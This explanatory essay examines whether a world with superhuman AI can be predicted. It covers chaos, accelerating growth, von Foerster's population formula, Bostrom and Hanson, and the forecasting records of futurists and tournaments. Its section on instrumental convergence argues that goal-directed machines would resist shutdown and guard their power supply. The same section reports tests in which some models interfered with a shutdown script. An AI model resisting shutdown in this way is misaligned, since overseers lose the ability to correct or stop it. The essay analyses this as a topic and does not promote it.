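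Popper said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". Even if the proof is sound, it would not rule out a much faster outsider working out what we will discover. It also doesn't depend on the date, so it would have applied to people in 1800 just as it applies to us, although people who make discoveries faster will meet surprises sooner.

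### Twelve bounces

Chaos can make a system unpredictable even to a forecaster who knows all its rules. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. To simplify the problem, he ignores friction and the table's slope.

Two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points on its curved surface, so they bounce off at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces, the factor is at least 5^N.

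Twelve bounces multiply any error in the ball's position by about 244 million. If you know the position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, your error after 12 bounces is 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so you can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

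Better instruments help only a little. If you know a ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimeter, you can predict its path for about six bounces. Measuring the position 10,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only about six more. Unlike the Singularity, chaos would limit what superhuman minds can predict as well as what we can.

Heninger argues that chaos also limits what any mind can achieve, because you can't plan a reliable strategy around something you can't predict. Professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and shooting it up ramps that bring it back. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this type of argument proves too much, since you could replace "superintelligence" with "humans" throughout and reach the same conclusion about us. Yet people carry out plans in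 a world full of chaotic systems. Pinball players can do so without predicting the ball's twelfth bounce because they catch it after each shot.

An observer might therefore be able to predict where a skilled player's ball will end up, but not where an unattended ball will go. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, but here the observer doesn't know the steps because of chaos.

### A simple model of speed

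Heninger's limit is counted in bounces, so if the ball moved twice as fast, you could still predict its path for 12 bounces, but only half as far ahead in time. Similarly, forecasters may not be able to predict as many years ahead when technology changes faster.

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster can see a fixed amount of change ahead, called C. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can see before forecasts are no better than guesses. In this model, it is the time that C takes to happen, and it depends on how the rate of change behaves:

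- If the rate is steady, at r units a year, the horizon is always C/r years.
- If the rate grows exponentially, by a fraction g each year, the horizon is (1/g) × ln(1 + gC/r), where r is the rate on the day of the forecast. This shrinks as r rises but never reaches zero.
- If the rate is 1/(T − t), the horizon is (T − t)(1 − e^−C). With C = 1, this is about 63% of the time left before T.

The table compares them for a forecaster with C = 1. Each case starts 30 years before T, with the rate at 1/30 of a unit a year.

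| Years left before T | Horizon with a steady rate | Horizon if the rate doubles every 20 years | Horizon if the rate is 1/(T − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 years | 20.6 years | 19.0 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 15.9 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 12.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 30 years | 10.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 30 years | 9.3 years | 0.6 years |

With exponential acceleration, the horizon keeps shrinking, but T is an ordinary date that the forecaster can first see from about 13 years away. In the last column, the forecaster never sees T, and greater skill doesn't solve the problem. With C = 5, a forecaster 30 years before T could see 29.8 years ahead, but nobody could see past T, because the formula requires an infinite amount of change before it.

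If the rate of change stops rising before T, forecasters can eventually see past T. Suppose the rate follows 1/(T − t) until one year before T and then stays at one unit a year. On the day it levels off, a forecaster who can see through one unit of change (C = 1) can see exactly as far as T, and the next day can see past it. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made the same point in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, saying that adding a simple term for resistance removes any singularity and that there is always some resistance.

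Among other simplifications, the model treats change as a single quantity and a forecaster's skill as fixed. If better data and computers made C grow as fast as the rate of change grows, the horizon would stay the same under exponential acceleration.

### The population formula

Von Foerster's population formula is a real example of the last column, because a population equal to 180 billion/(T − t) grows at a yearly rate of 1/(T − t). Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to stay alive and grow faster. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Unlike Malthus, the team expected technology to prevent famine, and wrote, as Gibbs reports, that their great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death".

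When the formula was published, the world's population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, writes that under the formula it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 28 billion people for mid-2020, roughly three and a half times the real figure of 7.8 billion. For mid-2023, it gives about 53 billion, whereas Yakovenko puts the real population at 8.06 billion.

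For about 30 years, though, the formula's estimates were too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula gives about 4.6 billion people for that year, but the world had about 5 billion. Anyone who checked it then would have had good reason to trust it more.

The date of the singularity was also less secure than it looked. Von Foerster's team calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But in Yakovenko's newer fit, the population followed a slower curve until about 1700, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. Elizabeth, who died in 1603, would probably have been wrong by more than a thousand years. Yakovenko attributes the change of curve to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. Elizabeth's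 advisers could not have foreseen these developments, much as Popper would have expected. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes more generally that the large statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date for a singularity.

How seriously von Foerster took the extrapolation is disputed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some kind of limit to develop. Von Foerster's paper does discuss a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. The suggestions it lists include laws and heavy taxes on larger families. So von Foerster considered smaller families but did not foresee that birth rates would fall in many countries without such laws.

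Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, warns that accelerating growth in AI may not last. Many things grow faster and faster for a while and then level off, so evidence that something is accelerating now is not evidence that it will keep accelerating through many further doublings.

### Smooth curves or fog

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil drew a more hopeful conclusion from accelerating change. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. When one technology slows down, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Together, these curves form a long, smooth one that a forecaster can extend. Kurzweil extended it to 2045, his date for the Singularity, by which he meant a profound transformation of human abilities, not a limit on prediction.

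Some curves have been smooth enough to extrapolate. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. A forecaster in 1972 who assumed a doubling every two years would have predicted 117 billion, an error of about 3% after half a century of extremely fast change. But the forecaster would have learned almost nothing about what people would do with the chips. Kurzweil's method can therefore work without refuting Popper, because it can predict a total without predicting the discoveries behind it.

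But von Foerster's curve was smooth too, and there is reason to distrust the curves forecasters choose. Another commenter in Hanson's 1998 discussion observed that people had fixed on population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computing power, each time paying most attention to whatever was about to peak. He recalled calculating with his young son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

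A smooth trend can also hide how much effort it takes to sustain it. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors kept doubling only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Anyone who extends the curve has to assume that companies will keep increasing that investment.

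Hanson thinks foresight fades gradually rather than stopping at a fixed point, a more modest view than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. In a July 1998 message in the *Re: The Singularity* thread, he answered a correspondent who had claimed that prediction gets harder as the Singularity approaches. Hanson wrote that prediction always gets harder the further ahead you look, whatever the starting date, and asked why there should be one special date beyond which it becomes harder still.

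The horizon model partly supports each of them. If change is accelerating, how far ahead we can forecast does depend on the starting date. In the table's exponential column, a 15-year forecast is possible at the start but not 20 years later. But the horizon only moves closer gradually. Hanson's special date appears only in the last column, where the amount of change is infinite.

### Can growth run away?

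Growth could follow the last column if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better at designing machines than the one before, and so finishes its design work in proportionately less time. If the first generation takes a year, the second takes about 11 months, and infinitely many generations fit into 11 years. If the first improvement is 10% but each later one is only nine-tenths the size of the one before, the machines never become more than about 2.65 times as good as the first.

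In his 1998 critique of Vinge, Hanson argued that improvements would get smaller because designers make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of each further year eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the 20th century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks also got harder. In Hanson's view, a one-time gain in intelligence should produce a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth.

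That September, Hanson restated the dispute as one about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this was likely to happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. The second objection is less serious than it looks, because people were still doing most of the thinking, which limited how much faster computers could help.

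Thorstad adds five objections. The simplest is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he thinks the growth in question is extraordinary. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months. It reaches a thousand times its original level just before 18 months, when the formula goes to infinity.

His next objection, like Hanson's, is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder for anyone to find.

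The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the opposite assumption, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

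Falling productivity doesn't settle the question, though, because chip research shows that progress can continue at a constant pace if the research effort grows quickly enough. Training human researchers takes decades, whereas an AI that can do research can be copied. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Hanson's and Thorstad's examples all come from fields whose products could not do research themselves.

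Thorstad also objects that computing faces physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He further argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

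This last argument depends on the scale of measurement. It measures chess performance in Elo ratings, where each additional 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold every eight years, which is exponential. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest measures that grow exponentially, and this ratio is one. It doesn't show that intelligence itself grows exponentially, because nobody has established which scale is right.

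Thorstad's remaining objection is about bottlenecks. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work of building the next model, but the remaining tenth still needed experiments or human decisions at the old pace, research would go ten times faster and then stop accelerating. So the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes does not, by itself, show how much faster its research is going.

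A bottleneck of this kind would prevent a wall, but forecasters still couldn't see as far ahead as before. In the horizon model, if a steady rate of change rose tenfold and stayed there, a forecaster who used to see 30 years ahead would see three.

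## What can still be predicted about a world with superhuman minds?

Seeing three years ahead is still much better than seeing nothing, which is what the strong unknowability claim implies for a world with superhuman minds. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, disputed that claim in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion. He began by separating three things that people meant by "the singularity":

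- Verticality: technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates an AI more intelligent than any human.
- Unpredictability: there is a date beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that superhuman machines would arrive, that technology would race ahead, and that people couldn't predict what would happen next, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition of the Singularity. If the first two happened and people could still predict some of what followed, either there would have been no Singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom thought this was only a question about words, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. In his reply, Vinge called verticality, or extremely rapid technological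 progress, just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

Bostrom was "not at all sure" that unpredictability would hold even if the other two did. He called it a very strong claim because it means we know little about the world after the Singularity and cannot find out more. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate how their actions would affect the result.

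This doesn't prove that prediction is possible, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. But someone who believes prediction is impossible could not reasonably prefer one way of reaching the Singularity to another, though they could still want to delay it because they like the world as it is. Vinge had such preferences, and wrote in the same discussion that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one. He also feared that human extinction might result from an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good.

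### "The Will of God"

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity, because this tended to create a mental block. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, had made the same complaint and distinguished three kinds of singularity. In a "transcension", people turn into something completely different and unknowable. An "inflexion point" is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. A "wall" is a date after which life gets too strange for us to predict or understand much of it.

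Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it was the most overwhelming. He thought it made people feel helpless, and discussions of it often ended with someone declaring that we can't predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as believers end a discussion with "It is the Will of God". The wall is a more modest idea because it depends on how much we understand and doesn't require posthumans to rewrite the laws of physics.

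Hanson met this attitude on the Extropians list. In the *Re: The Singularity* thread of July 1998, one member could not see how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about the world after the Singularity. Hanson took this as a refusal to inquire and offered his own paper, which made mathematical predictions about one aspect of that world. Another member, Dan Clemmensen, read it and replied in the same thread that it was well reasoned but started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. This is a better objection than saying that nobody can know, because Hanson can see from it what he would have to support.

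Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke his fans. Vinge didn't, but he did explain that by a wall he meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", which someone might still find. He also ranked the possible outcomes, though he called betting on them "really foolish now". In a message reproduced in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he said the most likely outcome was a very sudden Singularity arising from many small networked computers. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

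### What physics rules out

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commenters, pointed out that we can make predictions without certainty by judging some futures more likely than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but people could give him a very high probability of winning. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

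He suggested starting with what can be ruled out. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so very likely no mind will ever do either. If two halves of one of Vinge's merging minds were 100 light-years apart, one half would therefore wait at least 200 years for the other to answer a question.

We can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen expected that more limits of this kind remained to be found.

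Relativity is consistent both with posthumans who fill the galaxy and with posthumans who stay at home, and Nielsen wasn't sure that we could say much about their politics or economics. The limits also depend on how good our physics is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the 10th century had tried to set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th. Yampolskiy gives the usual reply, that we now understand some subjects well enough to be confident. For example, no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. Yet physicists have made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators, so an alchemist who correctly gave up on chemistry would still have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever make gold.

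Bostrom's boldest prediction was that a superintelligence would start colonizing space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, in about 200,000 years. That is very short compared with the age of the galaxy, so if another civilization had built such a mind long ago, it would probably have reached us. Yet we see no sign of anyone, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. Vinge had suggested that civilizations past their Singularity were too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, and Vinge admitted in his reply that the paradox was easier to explain if intelligent species destroyed themselves. Bostrom could still be right if civilizations that reach a Singularity are extremely rare. But he also needed a reason to think that a superintelligence would want to colonize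 space, since physics only makes it possible.

### Competition

Bostrom expected that we could use economics to predict some of the behavior of superhuman minds if there were many of them and no one was in charge. Suppose two of them each earn 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on something that brings in no income, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. If they start equal, the first owns two and a half times as much as the second after a century, and about 9,000 times as much after a thousand years. Most of the wealth would end up with minds that reinvest, and we can predict this without knowing what either mind thinks about or what the second one was buying.

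The argument fails without competition, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one superintelligence. A mind with no rivals could waste as much as it liked. Several minds could also agree to limit competition, as governments do now. It is also unclear what they would compete for. Nielsen thought that superhuman machines might want resources that humans don't use, just as people and bacteria can both thrive on the same planet. Vinge agreed that they might, and suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be left here with us.

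### Means that suit almost any goal

Suppose one machine aims to prove theorems, another to cure malaria and a third to build park benches. Each will achieve less if someone switches it off, and more if it has plenty of energy and computing power. If these machines plan by working backward from their goals, all of them are likely to protect their power supply. This is instrumental convergence, and it lets a forecaster predict something about a superhuman mind without knowing its goal.

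Arbital gives two conditions under which a machine would resist being switched off. The machine must know enough to realize that it is a computer with an off switch, and that it is less likely to reach its goals if someone uses the switch. It must also be able to choose its actions by their consequences across very different subjects. A chess program that plans brilliantly but knows only about chess doesn't fully meet either condition.

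In 2025 tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, some OpenAI models interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they had finished a set of math problems. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, but developers also reward models in training for finishing tasks and getting past obstacles, which could produce the same behavior in a model that had never reasoned about its own survival.

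We can also reason from the means to the existence of a goal. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital example in which people find a giant alien machine. They have no idea what it is for, but they recognize metal pipes, and superconducting cables that carry energy efficiently, so they can infer that someone intelligent built it for a purpose.

The weakness of these predictions is their generality. Predicting that a superhuman mind will want energy doesn't tell us whether it will build solar panels in space or take over our power stations, and the difference matters a great deal to us. Arbital also warns that if designers forbid one undesirable method, a powerful planner will tend to find the nearest method they forgot to forbid. The argument is also weaker for modest goals, because a machine that aims only to finish today's calculation has little use for a thousand years' supply of energy.

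### Bostrom's tracks

The year before Hanson's discussion, in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom had proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction". His comment on Vinge contains an example, which he called the track hypothesis. It goes roughly like this:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so people can influence what these minds value.
2. A superintelligence will keep its most fundamental values.
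3. Its technology will give it great power to make the world fit those values.
4. Therefore the world will settle into whatever state contains the most of what it values.

Bostrom called each such end state an attractor, and the course of events that inevitably approached it a track. If the winning value were pleasure, for example, matter across colonized space would gradually become whatever produces the most pleasure. He thought only a fairly small number of values could plausibly win, namely those that many of the most influential people would hold when the first superintelligence was created. A forecaster could therefore list a few possible worlds without knowing which would come about.

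Many people would object to the second step because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier goal. Bostrom replied that this was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Instrumental convergence supports him, because a machine that let someone change its goal would probably produce fewer benches.

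Bostrom acknowledged several limits on prediction. The builders of a superhuman mind might make a serious mistake and give it values they never intended. Even if we knew which value would win, it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most of it. And we might know in the abstract what such a world contained but not what it was like to live there, such as how its extremely blissful experiences would feel. Bostrom thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, yet still be predictable. This last limit matters more to a novelist than to a government deciding how to regulate AI.

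The hypothesis also assumes that the winners want as much of something as possible, but many human values aren't like that. If the winners mainly wanted people to be free to run their own lives, the future would depend on what those people chose, and there might never be a final state. If several groups shared power, they might compromise on a world that none of them would have designed.

Bostrom replaced a question about superhuman minds with questions about humans. To know which outcome to expect, a forecaster has to work out who will build the first superintelligence, what they will want and whether they will make a mistake. These questions are hard, but they are the same kind of question that forecasters already face in politics and engineering.

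### The Age of Em

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the longest attempt to describe such a world. An em is an emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson assumes that, sometime in the next century or so, people will be able to scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, model how each type of cell handles signals, and run the model on a fast computer. The em thinks and talks like the person whose brain was scanned. He also assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of AI that can do most human jobs, and that people can copy ems and speed them up but change how they think only slightly.

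Hanson applies standard results to these assumptions, mostly from economics but also from physics, computer science and psychology. For example, suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and a good em lawyer earns $50. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies. As the number of lawyers grows, their pay falls, and copying stops being profitable only when the pay is close to $1. The same happens in every other job that ems can do. Hanson concludes that most ems would earn barely enough to cover their running costs, and that humans, who can't live on so little, would have to retire and live on their investments. Since employers would copy the most productive workers, most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

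Hanson predicts that a typical em (an emulated human mind) would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. A signal takes at least 0.13 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth and return, which would feel to such an em like more than two minutes. Ems who work together would therefore need to be near each other, and he expects them to crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where cooling the computers would be a major expense. The economy might double about once a month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. He thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

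Hanson didn't expect all of this to come true. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the situations that might result if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% once he allowed for the chance that they don't.

Some reviewers thought Hanson had made the ems too human. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought that people who could run and copy minds would probably also find ways to alter them. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued that buyers would want extremely docile workers and select for docility much more strongly than Hanson supposed. Both objections, like Hanson's own argument, start from what competition would reward. Economists can work out what follows from a given kind of worker, but they can't settle how easily engineers could change one.

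The assumption that ems (emulated human brains) will come first also looks weaker than it did in 2016. The AI systems that have advanced fastest since then are neural networks trained on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Ems are only weakly superhuman, so a science of human behavior still applies to them. Hanson can describe their offices and cities in detail because he assumes they are unlike the minds Vinge thought we could not understand. He says much less about what comes after the age of em, when minds might stop being human.

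### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the AI that companies are already building. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

The estimate multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about two and a half times a year. Together, these allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI systems and human researchers were doing equal amounts of work on some date, then two years later, on these trends, the AI systems would be doing 625 times as much as before, and total research effort would have risen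 about 300-fold.

Progress would rise less than effort, because good ideas get harder to find. The trends also cannot last forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as electricity supply. But in their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that progress would still be very fast even if computing power stopped growing soon and AI did not speed up its own development.

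To illustrate much faster progress, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, the first person walks on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis, which really took 13 days, is over in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

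People would not think any faster even if technology advanced faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation, while slow or expensive experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics.

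From this they predict which decisions people will face, but not what people will choose. Their list includes how to control new weapons, who gets to direct superhuman AI, what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space, and it also has an entry for "unknown unknowns". They argue that some of these decisions can't wait for a superhuman adviser, because the decisions will come up before one exists or because the best time to act will have passed by then. Bostrom thought this kind of preparation would make no sense if the future were completely unpredictable.

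But like Hanson, they base their numbers on minds of human quality. The century they compress is the one humans would have produced by 2125 at roughly the rate of the last hundred years. They expect smarter AI to speed up research further. They point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. A mind only slightly outside the human range might therefore make an enormous difference, but they don't estimate how large.

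## Have forecasts become less accurate as AI has advanced?

If change keeps accelerating while people's skill at forecasting stays the same, a five-year forecast made today should be less accurate than one made 30 years ago. To tell whether this is happening, we need to know how accurate forecasts were before AI began to advance quickly.

### Scoring the science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought hard about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. As he explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research ignored the writers' fiction and gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews,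 about a third of their nonfiction. Leech and Yagudin extracted every prediction about technology they could find, marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

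| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be being planned, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it.

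Karnofsky called the three writers' record "mediocre" but not "hopeless". The record is hard to judge more exactly because nobody knows what score a careless guesser would have got on the same subjects. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Still, if a writer gets nearly half of his difficult predictions right over 30 years or more, the future is not completely opaque to him.

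Professional futurists did no better. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. One reader of the book thought Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% confident in their forecasts.

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil made one set of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019, so his accuracy can be compared at ten and twenty years ahead. Volunteers who judged the 2009 set found about as many predictions true or partly true as false or partly false. In the 2019 set, 52% were judged simply false, and the false and partly false predictions outnumbered the true and partly true ones by almost three to one. The 34 volunteers who judged the 2019 set agreed completely on only five of its 105 statements, all of which they called false. Most of the five were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely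 include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

### Twenty-five years of probabilities

None of these writers gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they knew which of their predictions were likely to be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that particular borders would change. The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

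Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). The score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

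On nuclear weapons, specialists in the subject averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Tetlock and colleagues also compared them with a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how many of the countries would change status but not which ones. The specialists easily beat this forecaster at both 10 and 25 years, so their prediction horizon on this subject was more than 25 years away.

Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097, against 0.092 for the others, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead. So how far ahead people could predict varied by subject, even in the same period.

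The study was small, and Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so a few correct forecasts made a large difference. The researchers tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if events had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if someone had used nuclear weapons in a war.

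### Always twenty years away

Forecasts of AI were much worse, even when AI was advancing slowly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, the earliest from the 1950s. They reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range. Most of the dates had not yet passed, so they could not score the predictions directly and instead looked for signs that experts knew something other people didn't.

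Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

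Experts' poor record at forecasting human-level AI has been attributed more to the task than to the experts themselves. People learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. This explanation doesn't depend on smarter minds or accelerating change, and it means that forecasts of AI's arrival were already very inaccurate before any later decline.

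### Forecasts made in 2022

Forecasters get feedback sooner if they predict smaller steps. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on what AI went on to achieve:

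| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
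| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance has a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters' four wrong answers came from one large mistake, underestimating how fast those models would improve. Multiplying their probabilities gives odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four results happening, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

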